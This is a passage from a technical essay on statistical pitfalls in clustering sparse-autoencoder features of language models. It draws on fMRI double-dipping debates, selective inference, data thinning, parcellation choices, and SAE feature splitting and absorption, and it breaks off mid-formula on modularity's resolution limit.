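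An SAE with a fixed random decoder would also be a better null for the prediction test on lobes. Li and colleagues drew their random directions after the firing patterns were settled, which removed any link between the two. If the random directions are fixed before training, the encoder can learn to fire each feature when the activation vector points in that feature's direction, so lobes might be predictable even from untrained directions. If the classifier did as well with this SAE as with a normal one, the result would reflect how SAEs work and not how concepts are arranged in the model. This is also a proposal without results so far.

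### Why a random network is a low bar

Méloux and colleagues call the correction of dead-salmon artefacts "a very low bar". A random network has learned nothing, so almost any effect of training is enough to distinguish a trained network from it. This would probably be true even if the trained network's features formed one smooth gradient from code to prose, because training makes related words similar. Comparison with a random network can therefore show that a pattern depends on training, but not that it has boundaries.

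How strict the test is also depends on how a study randomises the network. Heap and colleagues found that networks with re-randomised weights resembled the trained model more than networks with their original starting weights did, probably because the re-randomised weights kept the scale of the trained ones. A study that compares its clusters only with a network at its starting weights is therefore using an easier test.

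Failing to beat a random-network baseline doesn't make a cluster meaningless either. If code tokens form a group in any network that processes the text, the group reflects a real property of the text, but it isn't evidence of what the model has learned.

Networks trained on different data provide a stricter null. Patil and colleagues compared each of their physics networks with untrained networks and with networks trained on different equations. For one equation, a probe recovered one term from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks scored below 0.08. Since most of those networks had been trained, the difference can't come from training in general. The equivalent for the code lobe would be a language model trained on text with all code removed. If its features still formed a code lobe when it processed programs, the lobe would not depend on training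 on code.

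## When is evidence for a cluster circular?

A null model misleads if the researcher used the data to decide what to score but didn't include that step in the null. Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose or define something and to test it. In circular selection, a researcher picks the voxels or features that show an effect and then measures the effect in them using the same data. In circular clustering, an algorithm divides the data into groups that differ, and the researcher then uses the same data to test whether the groups differ. Neuroscientists argued publicly about circular selection in 2009, and statisticians have since developed several remedies for circular clustering.

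### Correlations above the ceiling

In the 2000s, some fMRI studies of personality and emotion reported very strong correlations. In one, 13 people experienced social rejection in a game, and their distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such figures were higher than the measurements allowed. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation one can expect to observe:

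$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

A measure's reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for the fMRI signal of a voxel. Even if a personality trait and a voxel's activity were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between their measurements would then be only about 0.74.

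"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) reports a survey of how researchers had calculated 274 significant correlations in 55 articles. Researchers replied for 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, they had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels.

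Vul and colleagues showed the effect by simulating experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels containing only noise. With so few people, a voxel must correlate with behaviour at more than about 0.7 to pass their threshold, and dozens do so by chance. Averaging these voxels can raise the correlation to about 0.99, because their unrelated noise largely cancels out while the chance match with behaviour remains. In real scans, less of the noise cancels because neighbouring voxels share some of it.

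Circular selection can also create an apparent difference between two groups of people. In a study of jealousy, activity in one region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and another region showed the reverse. The researchers had picked each region because its correlation was high in one sex, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

Vul and colleagues proposed choosing the voxels using half of the scanner runs and measuring the correlation in the other half. They also suggested choosing voxels by anatomy, or by a comparison that ignores the behavioural measure.

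### What the criticised researchers disputed

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that these studies rested on a single test, which searched the whole brain for correlations different from zero and corrected for the number of voxels. The correlations reported afterwards only described the result. Lieberman and colleagues accepted that such correlations are biased upwards but estimated the bias at a modest 0.12, based on the correlations in the critics' survey.

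In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, a correlation must look very large to pass a strict threshold.

The statisticians Lindquist and Gelman distinguished whether a correlation exists from how large it is in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*. With a proper correction for the number of tests, the evidence that the correlation is not zero is still valid, but its reported size "will be radically inflated". They suggested estimating all voxels together in one model that pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

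In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that nobody had disputed how the researchers calculated the correlations or that the results were inflated. Vul and colleagues themselves disputed the claim that the figures had served only as descriptions. One of the criticised papers had compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, against 16% for a questionnaire.

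The size of the inflation remained uncertain. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. One case is weak evidence about the others. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in their survey, 66 came from circular analyses. Sample size also mattered, as Yarkoni had argued. Larger studies reported smaller correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular.

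### Decoding random numbers

Also in 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular result and the distortion may be small.

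One of their examples shows how an analysis can be circular even when the data are split. People in a scanner saw pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered runs. It identified both the type of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy. But they had first used all the runs to choose voxels that responded differently between conditions. When they applied the same procedure to random numbers, the accuracy was just as high.

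Choosing voxels from the training runs alone reduced accuracy on the random data to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular selection had therefore exaggerated a real effect of object type and produced a false effect of task. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each part of the data serves once as the test set, is also circular unless the analyst repeats every choice within each split, using only the training data.

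The distortion can also occur in a region that is truly active. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region respond equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They chose voxels by the difference between A and D, with proper correction, and then tested for a difference between A and B. At the 5% level, the test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected by chance. The selection had favored voxels in which noise raised the response to A.

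Their rule lets a researcher use the same data for selection and testing only if the researcher can show that the selection could not influence the result if there were no real effect. Otherwise, the researcher should test on separate data, or simulate the full procedure, including the selection, on data without the effect.

Ten years later, Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, judged that the problem persisted but could soon disappear. Splitting the data still left few participants in each part, since the average fMRI study in 2015 had only 19. Button also argued that a split is not enough, because a researcher can still pick a selection rule after seeing which one gives an interesting result. To prevent this, researchers can register their analysis plan before collecting data. By March 2019, the Open Science Framework, a public registry, had 102 entries for fMRI studies, about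 one for every 256 fMRI articles published since the service began in 2013. Eye-tracking research had about one entry for every 15 articles. These figures are indirect evidence about circularity, because Button did not repeat the 2009 survey.

In some parcellation studies, researchers test their maps on data they didn't use to make them. Ren, Guo and Guo (2019), in *A connectivity-based parcellation improved functional representation of the human cerebellum*, made their maps from one scanning session of 57 people. They compared these maps with existing atlases on the same people's second session and on 17 other people, and the results were consistent.

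### Groups that are bound to differ

In circular clustering, the groups themselves come from the data. Suppose somebody draws 100 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and splits them at the median. There are no groups, but the upper half has an expected mean of about 0.80 and the lower half of about −0.80. The standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. An ordinary t-test then gives

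$$t \approx \frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{1/50+1/50}} \approx 13$$

which corresponds to a p-value of around $10^{-23}$. The test assumes that somebody assigned the numbers to groups without looking at them. More data does not help. With 10,000 draws, the halves have the same expected means, and $t$ rises to about 130.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes a less obvious form of circular analysis. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. Activity then seems to rise in the neurons that started low and fall in those that started high. This can happen even if the treatment does nothing, because neurons end up in the low group partly by chance, and their activity tends to be nearer the average when measured again.

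Circular evidence is least reliable when the real differences between clusters are weak. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated data, clustered it, and used the same data to calculate ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. Only 37% of the intervals contained the true value when there were no real differences, compared with 86% when the differences were moderate and 91% when they were strong.

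### Why a second sample may not help

Forming the groups on one half of the data and testing them on the other is still circular if the values being tested also determine which group each data point joins. For example, if we use the median of the first sample of random numbers as a cut-off and split 100 new random numbers at that point, the new groups again have means near ±0.80, and $t$ is again about 13.

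Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of pure noise. They clustered a training set, assigned each test observation to a cluster using its three nearest neighbours in the training set, and tested for differences between the clusters in the test set. The test still produced far too many false positives.

A split does work if the same items appear in both halves and keep their labels. Suppose the 100 numbers are noisy measurements of 100 identical objects. If we group the objects by the first measurement and compare the groups on a second, the expected difference is zero. The split-half method of Vul and colleagues works because each voxel appears in every run. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) applies the same idea to economic units observed over time. In simulations, its split-sample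 test kept false positives at the intended rate, whereas ordinary tests that ignored the clustering step produced far too many. However, if the units' relative performance changes between the two periods, the test's result applies only to the later one.

For feature clusters, the features are the items and the documents are the repeated measurements. A researcher can cluster features on some documents and test the clusters on others without reassigning any feature, which avoids the problem that Gao and colleagues found. The problem returns if the researcher trains a new SAE, assigns its features to the old clusters by their co-activation, and then tests whether the clusters differ in co-activation.

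### Selective inference

Selective inference keeps all the data and changes the p-value instead. Gao and colleagues ask how often the averages of two clusters would be at least this far apart, among datasets in which the algorithm returns the same two clusters:

$$p = P\big(\text{distance} \ge \text{observed distance} \,\big|\, \text{same two clusters}\big)$$

The test moves the clusters together or apart along the line between their averages and finds the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. It then compares the observed distance only with those distances. In one example, the averages are 4 units apart and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance above 2.8, so the test excludes distances below 2.8.

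The same reasoning applies to the median split. For two groups of 50 fixed in advance, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.2, so a difference of 1.596 is eight standard errors from zero. But the split returns the same halves only while they don't overlap. The lowest number in the upper half is typically about 0.025 above the highest number in the lower half, so the halves can move only that much closer before the split changes. The test should therefore count only differences above 1.571, and about 37% of those exceed 1.596, which makes the p-value 0.37 instead of nearly zero.

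This version of the method assumes independent, normally distributed observations with a known variance. An estimate based on the spread within the two halves would be too low, at 0.60 instead of 1, and the same data would give a p-value of about 0.06. To make the calculation feasible, Gao and colleagues also condition on more than the clusters, which makes real differences harder to detect. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) recovers some of the lost power by adding randomness to the clustering.

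Chen and Witten (2022) first extended the approach to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. In *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, Chen and Gao (2023) test one variable at a time, as biologists do when they look for genes that distinguish two clusters of cells. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) applies selective inference to k-means on a neural network's internal representations, which is closer to clustering prompts by their activations than to clustering features. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering and Bhalla and colleagues used Leiden, so neither study could directly use the k-means or hierarchical versions of selective inference.

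A valid p-value may also fail to show that clusters are distinct groups. If items lie along a smooth gradient, the upper and lower halves have different means, and a correct test will detect this. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a valid comparison of two selected clusters does not by itself support conclusions about underlying populations. To draw such conclusions, one has to run the entire clustering procedure on data from a suitable null, such as the smooth random labels described earlier, and compare the results with the original clusters.

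### Data thinning

Data thinning creates two datasets from one by splitting every observation instead of dividing the observations between them. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, showed how to do this for several common distributions, including the normal and the Poisson, which describes counts of independent events. For a Poisson count, one assigns each counted event at random to one of two piles, and the two totals are independent. For a normal variable $x$ with standard deviation 1, one draws a random number $z$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 and sets

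$$x_1 = \frac{x}{2} + z, \qquad x_2 = \frac{x}{2} - z$$

The parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to $x$ and are independent. If we group the 100 random numbers by their $x_1$ values and compare the groups' $x_2$ values, the expected difference is zero. Every item keeps its label throughout.

Each part is noisier relative to the signal than the original data, and the method depends on knowing the distribution. If the true standard deviation were 2 and the researcher assumed 1, the parts would correlate at 0.6 and the test would be circular again. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) extends the method to more distributions, but not to all.

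Feature activations would be difficult to thin. They are zero on most tokens, and a feature that fires once in a document is likely to fire there again, so its firings are not independent. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) offers a test that can be used after clustering gene counts with many extra zeros, which earlier methods did not cover. SAE activations, however, are not counts. Researchers who can run new text through the model have little need for any of these methods.

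### Circular steps in feature clustering

Each step in the table can make a feature cluster look better supported than it is.

| Circular step | Why the result looks good | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name a cluster from some passages and check the name on the same ones | The name describes their accidents as well as what they share | Check the name on new documents |
| Score coherence on the activations that formed the clusters | The algorithm joined features because they fired together there | Score the same clusters on new documents |
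| Ablate many clusters and report the largest effect | The winner is partly lucky | Choose on some prompts, measure on others |
| Try several thresholds and report the best result on a task | The best setting partly fits noise in that task | Fix the settings on a different set of examples |
| Cluster prompts, then test which features differ between the clusters | The algorithm separated the prompts by those features | Compare groups known in advance, such as languages |

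The amount of coherence due to chance depends on the amount of text and on how often the features fire. In 1,000 independent blocks, the phi of two unrelated common features varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If a researcher keeps the top 1% of such pairs, their average phi will be about 0.08 on the same blocks and zero on new ones. With 200,000 blocks, roughly the most that Li and colleagues could have obtained from 50,000 documents, the 0.08 average falls to 0.006. Rare features are still a problem, because two features that each fire in 10 of 200,000 blocks have a phi of 0.1 if they share a single block. Among 1,000 such features, about 250 pairs would share a block by chance.

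Li and colleagues formed their lobes using 50,000 documents and named them using 10,000 documents from the same collection. Sampling noise is unlikely to matter much for groups of thousands of features. But features that often fire in the same blocks of text must be more active in some blocks than in others. The naming step usefully shows that these differences follow document type, but it isn't separate evidence that the lobes exist. Singling out phi, which matched the decoder directions best of the five scores, is a mild form of circular selection, but choosing the best of five can't explain a result 954 standard deviations above chance.

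Choosing among several descriptions creates a similar bias. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had a language model describe a feature, then let it revise the description up to four times. They ranked all the descriptions on seven measures, and a revised one came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time, so the results don't show that revising improves a typical description. A fairer test would pick one revision and compare it with the original on new prompts.

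The same researchers cluster the prompts, then test which features distinguish groups of prompts. Their notation leaves open whether these groups are the clusters or come from labels the prompts already had. If they are the clusters, the p-values are circular, and correcting for the number of features tested does not fix this.

Ablation studies are prone to circular selection because researchers often test many clusters and discuss the one with the largest effect. If none of the 814 clusters that Bhalla and colleagues found had any effect on a task, and the errors were independent and normal, the largest estimate would still average 3.2 standard errors above zero. In simulations by Neufeld, Perry and Witten, the ordinary 90% interval for the highest-scoring of several equal candidates contained its true value less than 1% of the time. In a case with one truly better candidate, intervals widened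 to allow for the number of candidates contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate scored highest. A study that picks one cluster for its effect on mathematics and another for its effect on code can also produce a false contrast between them, as the jealousy study may have done.

Some interpretability studies have kept these steps apart. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their supernodes before measuring any intervention. Bhalla and colleagues tested their methods by adding a known trait, such as overconfidence, to 5% of the training prompts, and used a separate artificial dataset to find the trait's direction in the model's activations. They also predicted how training would change the model, with the outcome measured from responses the model wrote after training. This test avoids circular selection as long as they fixed the clusters and their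 settings before looking at those responses.

### New text, same autoencoder

Brain researchers could defend using the same data twice by pointing out that scanning was expensive and that half of 19 people is very few. This defense rarely applies to studies of models, because running another 10,000 documents through a small model takes little compute. A study can therefore use separate documents to form the clusters, choose the settings, name the clusters and test them. Running the same documents again doesn't provide a new measurement, because the activations will be practically identical.

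The data should be split by whole documents. Blocks from one document share a topic and often a vocabulary, so putting some in each half leaks information between the halves. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn of a similar leak in fMRI, where slow changes in the signal can span two sets of scans. Copies of a document should also go in the same half.

Testing a cluster on new documents doesn't rule out artifacts of the SAE, so a cluster made of pieces of one split feature will still pass every held-out test. To find out whether a cluster depends on a particular SAE, researchers have to train another SAE on the same model, cluster its features without using the first result, and compare the two sets of clusters.

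Evidence from new data can also be circular if it only confirms what researchers already knew. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which researchers test a new hypothesis against a weak alternative instead of against existing knowledge. Finding that a code lobe beats shuffled labels on new documents may be an example, since researchers already knew that programs contain semicolons and the word "return", and that SAEs have features for such tokens.

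## How many clusters should there be, and how much depends on the number?

Most parcellations depend on a number that somebody chose. k-means divides any data into as many groups as the user requests. Boundary mapping needs a threshold and the Leiden algorithm needs a resolution, and these settings indirectly determine the number of groups. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of regions in the same data without disagreeing about any measurement.

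### Is there a right number of brain regions?

Some brain mappers doubt that there is a single correct number of regions, because the brain has structure at several levels. The visual system consists of many areas, and one of them, V1, contains an orderly map of the visual field. On this view, 7 networks and 400 parcels can both describe the same cortex correctly. The number also depends on what one measures. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, the tissue's fine structure changes mainly from the inner to the outer side, while long-range connections change mainly from front to back. A map with a border wherever either property changes will have more regions than a map of one property, and adding a third property could raise the number again.

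Other researchers expect a definite count, at least for cortical areas in the classical sense. Brodmann counted 43 by cell structure. Oskar and Cécile Vogt, in whose laboratory he worked, counted about 200 by studying myelinated nerve fibres, and they attributed the difference to borders Brodmann had missed. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Broere, 2023) recounts that other anatomists reacted badly, one of them writing that the Vogts had carried subdivision to "an extreme that can only be described as fantastic". Brodmann's map became the standard reference, and most neuroscientists forgot the Vogts' work.

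### Three counts near 180

Nieuwenhuys and Broere rebuilt the Vogts' map by transferring old drawings of sections through three brains to a standard brain. The resulting map has 182 areas. They point out that two other programmes also arrived at about 180 areas per hemisphere. One produced the Glasser atlas. In the other, Karl Zilles, Katrin Amunts and their colleagues analysed cell structure and the density of receptors for chemical messengers in ten brains. That makes about 360 areas across both hemispheres, which is within the estimate of 300 to 400 that Schaefer and colleagues cite.

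Similar totals from three methods are weaker evidence for a definite count than they seem. The Zilles and Amunts programme had covered only about 80% of the cortex by 2024, so its total can't be a complete count. A total also determines only the average size of an area, so methods with similar totals could still place the borders differently.

In *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex*, Nieuwenhuys and Glasser (2024) compared the borders of two maps they had helped make. They found 61 "loci of concordance", places where an area or set of areas in one map corresponds to an area or set of areas in the other.

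| Fibre map | Glasser atlas | Number of loci |
|---|---|---|
| One area | One area | 33 |
| One area | Several areas | 13 |
| Several areas | One area | 12 |
| Several areas | Several areas | 3 |

Only 33 areas, or 18% of either map, have a single counterpart in the other. In the strip of cortex for touch, four narrow areas match one to one. In the temporal lobe, the researchers found only two matching places. One is the cortex for hearing, which the fibre map divides into 14 areas and the Glasser atlas into 5. Elsewhere the Glasser atlas is finer, with five areas where the fibre map has one. The totals agree partly because such differences cancel out.

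The comparison may also exaggerate the disagreement. The two researchers had no usable computer file of the fibre map's surface, so they matched areas together by eye, mainly by relative position. The fibre map comes from very few brains, and areas vary in position from person to person. While preparing the comparison, the researchers also concluded that some frontal areas in the fibre map were far too wide, and redrew them. The 33 one-to-one matches are good candidates for real areas, but the similar total number of areas in each map adds little evidence that the areas are real.

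### Letting the data choose

Researchers who want to choose the number of parcels from the data can't use homogeneity, because it rises with the number of parcels even in random maps. They usually rely on either stability, an internal index, or prediction.

To measure stability, a researcher clusters two random halves of the data into $k$ groups, compares the two maps and repeats this for other values of $k$. A common way to compare them starts from the Rand index $R$, the share of all pairs of places that the two maps treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects this for $E$, the value expected by chance:

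$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R-E}{1-E}$$

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical maps. Yeo and colleagues used stability to help choose their 7 and 17 networks.

Stability is high when one division into $k$ groups is clearly better than all others. Suppose three tight groups of equal size lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. With $k=2$, joining the left pair is as good as joining the right pair, so the result varies between samples, and three is correctly the more stable number. If the groups lie at 0, 1 and 5, k-means always joins the first two, and two groups are as stable as three. This fits the view that several numbers can be right at once. But points spread evenly from 0 to 1 also have a single best division into two, at 0.5, and large samples will reproduce it closely. So a stable number is not evidence of gaps between groups, and it can also come from an artefact that recurs in every scan.

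Internal indices use only the clustered data. The Caliński–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them:

$$\text{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

$W$ is the total squared distance of the $n$ points from their own group's centre, and $B$ is the total squared distance of those centres from the overall centre, with each centre counted once for every point in its group. For 1,000 points spaced evenly along a line, the index is about 3,000 with two groups, 11,000 with ten and 92,000 with 100. For 1,000 points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube, it is about 81 when the cube is cut into halves, 59 for quarters and 41 for eighths. Neither set contains any groups, yet choosing the number with the highest index would give many groups on the line and two in the cube. Decoder directions have thousands of dimensions, so a small number of clusters chosen this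 way may be little evidence of how the features are grouped.

Prediction on held-out data is better protected against noise, but the number it selects depends on how much data there is. Suppose a quantity rises evenly from 0 to 1 along $n$ places, and each measurement adds noise with variance $s^2$. A researcher cuts the line into $k$ equal parcels and uses each parcel's average to predict a new measurement. Leaving out the noise in the new measurement, which no map could predict, the expected squared error is

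$$\frac{1}{12k^2} + \frac{s^2 k}{n}$$

The first term is the detail lost by averaging, and the second is the noise in the averages. With 1,000 places and $s^2 = 1$, the error is smallest with five or six parcels. Averaging 100 scans lowers $s^2$ to 0.01 and raises the best number to about 25, although there are still no borders. Researchers can run almost unlimited text through a model, so the best number of clusters by this criterion can keep rising as they add text.

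### What changes when the atlas changes

Messé (2019), in *Parcellation influence on the connectivity‐based structure–function relationship in the human brain*, used 144 parcellations and scans of 94 people to test how much results depend on the number of regions. For each pair of regions, he compared functional connectivity with the number of nerve-fibre paths between them, which software traced from diffusion MRI, a scan of how water moves through tissue.

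The correlation between the functional and fibre networks fell as the number of regions rose. But with more regions, a larger share of people had functional connections that resembled their own fibre network more than anyone else's. This share beat chance only in atlases with more than about 200 regions. The overlap between the two networks' communities hardly depended on the number of regions.

Messé tested whether noise explains why the correlation falls as the number of regions increases. When he sampled 60 points from every region, so that large regions no longer gave cleaner estimates, the correlation rose instead. But the fall remained when he switched to rank correlations, which made the fibre estimates far more reliable, so noise explains at most part of it.

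He also made 20 random parcellations to match each atlas in number of regions, and their results came close to those of the real atlases. After he removed the effect of distance from the fibre counts, most atlases beat the random ones on the first measure, but hardly any could still be used to identify people. He concluded that the choice of atlas is "most likely a matter of convenience" and suggested 200 to 300 regions as a compromise. Even so, more than 90% of pairs of atlases differed significantly on the first measure. The differences between people were much more consistent. Somebody with a high correlation in one atlas usually had a high one in the others, so comparisons between people are safer than a single reported value.

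Other steps of an analysis can matter more than the parcels. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* (Luppi, Gellersen and colleagues, 2024) tested 768 ways of turning fMRI data into a network. These combined four ways of defining regions, each used to produce three different numbers of regions from about 100 to 400, with different ways of cleaning the data, measuring connections and deciding which connections to keep. A good procedure had to produce similar networks for the same person on different occasions, distinguish between people, be little affected by head movement and detect the effect of the anaesthetic propofol.

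Only 9 of the 768 procedures passed every test. In two separate datasets, 38 procedures showed more change between two waking scans than between waking and anaesthesia, the reverse of the expected propofol effect. All 38 kept only connections above a fixed strength. The type of parcellation made no significant difference to overall performance, and finer maps did only slightly better. When the researchers relaxed their standard for similarity between scans, 35 procedures passed, and these included every combination of parcellation type and size.

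A graph of features also needs a rule for which links to keep. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, kept the top one per cent. If feature graphs behave like brain networks, that rule could matter more than the number of clusters, so researchers should vary it too.

In the more recent *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification*, Medvedeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2026) used functional connectivity to predict whether people had their eyes open or closed. They tried 256 procedures with four atlases of 116 to 426 regions, training on data from China and testing on data from Russia, then the reverse. The best procedure was right 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The way of measuring connectivity mattered most. When they trained on the Chinese data, the atlas with the fewest regions, AAL, did best and the one with the most did worst. When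 they trained on the Russian data, no two atlases differed significantly.

As in Arslan and colleagues' comparison, AAL predicted well although its borders match changes in function poorly. But the four atlases differ in type as well as in number of regions, and Medvedeva and colleagues warn that closing the eyes has an unusually strong effect on the brain. Predictions of subtler differences might depend more on the choice of atlas.

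These studies support the view that a parcellation need only be useful, provided that nobody treats its usefulness as evidence that its borders are correct, since random parcels are useful too. Usefulness also doesn't determine the right number of regions, because one of Messé's measures was higher with few regions and another with many.

### Features that split and features with gaps

Researchers clustering a language model's features first choose the width of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is the number of features in its dictionary. This determines what there is to cluster. They then choose the number of clusters or the resolution of the clustering.

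When researchers train a wider SAE on the same model, several narrow features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a wider SAE it became three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a broad feature being replaced by narrow ones that together cover what it covered and hardly overlap.

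When a feature splits, its pieces rarely fire on the same token, so clustering by joint firing on single tokens won't group them. For example, if a feature that fires on 9% of tokens splits into three equal, non-overlapping pieces, the phi of any two pieces is −0.03. But the pieces may have nearly the same decoder directions, and they may often fire within the same 256-token block. So whether they end up in the same cluster depends on the similarity measure.

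Splitting can also change how large a cluster looks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 features respond to code, and a wider SAE splits each of them into three but leaves the other 500 alone. Code now accounts for 75% of the features instead of 50%, although the model is the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by weighting each feature by its energy, which is its average squared strength. In a clean split, the energies of the pieces add up to the energy of the original, so code's share of the total energy would stay the same.

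Feature absorption leaves a gap in a broad feature. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops firing on "Lily" because another feature specialises in that name. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a derivation of why training encourages this. Let $w_1$ be the direction of a broad concept and $w_2$ that of a narrow concept that occurs only together with the broad one. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An SAE can rebuild the activations perfectly in two ways:

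| What the text contains | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept only | $w_1$ fires | $w_1$ fires |
| Both concepts | $w_1$ and $w_2$ fire | One feature with direction $w_1 + w_2$ fires |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer features fire, and the reconstruction is just as good. The same paper reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

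Absorption moves the two common similarity measures for clustering in opposite directions. It raises the cosine between the broad and narrow features from 0 to 0.71. If the broad concept occurs on 10% of tokens and the narrow one on 1%, it lowers phi from 0.30 to −0.03, because the two features no longer fire on the same token. Clusters from two SAEs could therefore differ even if both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. *C²R* (2026) proposes an extra training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption.

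### No final list of features

If wider and wider SAEs converged on a final list of features, that would settle the first of the two numbers. Leask and colleagues call the features canonical if the list is unique and complete and no feature breaks down into smaller ones. They tested whether SAEs find canonical features, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2b.

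One test of whether an SAE is complete is to add features to it from a wider SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the narrower SAE had missed something. For the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, reconstruction tended to improve when the added feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the narrower SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the larger of the two, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". The wider SAE therefore adds features that the narrower one missed, as well as splitting existing ones.

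"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features break down further by training a "meta-SAE", with a dictionary of only 2,304, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide SAE. The meta-SAE broke a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and its parts depend on the dictionary size chosen for it, so they aren't canonical either.

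The sparsity penalty can also produce combined features. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. If it instead has nine features, one for each combination, only one fires at a time. Those nine features can be divided into three groups equally well by colour or by shape. If the six original directions are at right angles, the blue square feature has a cosine of 0.5 with both the blue circle and red square features.

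Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the SAE width that suits their task. They studied only two models and no very wide SAEs, and they leave open whether another method could find canonical units.

Some later researchers treat the differences between SAEs as a fault to correct, and Suvorikova and colleagues cite work that trains SAEs to be more consistent. They themselves accept that one feature may correspond to several, and measure how. Their method resembles finding the cheapest way to ship goods. Each feature in one SAE supplies its share of the total energy, and each feature in the other receives its share. Shipping from feature $j$ to feature $k$ costs $2 - 2s_{jk}$, where $s_{jk}$ measures how similarly the two features fire:

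$$s_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t f_{jt}\, g_{kt}}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_{jt}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t g_{kt}^2}}$$

Here $f_{jt}$ and $g_{kt}$ are the strengths of the two features on token $t$. The cost is 0 if the strengths are always proportional and 2 if the features never fire together. In a clean split, the broad feature's energy goes to its pieces in proportion to their energies.

The optimal transport plan, computed with a small penalty that spreads out the transfers, also shows what fraction of a cluster's energy goes to each cluster in the other SAE. One could use this fraction to test whether a cluster persists when the SAE's width changes, but no results from such a test have been published so far. If nearly all of a narrow SAE cluster's energy goes to its best match in a wide SAE, that is good evidence of persistence when the match holds 5% of the wide SAE's total energy, but weak evidence when it holds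 90%, because a plan that ignored similarity would also send 90% of the cluster's energy there.

### The resolution limit

The second number, the one in the clustering, has a problem of its own when researchers cluster a graph by maximising modularity. Merging groups $a$ and $b$ raises modularity if

$$l_{ab} > \gamma\,\frac{K_a K_b}{2m}$$

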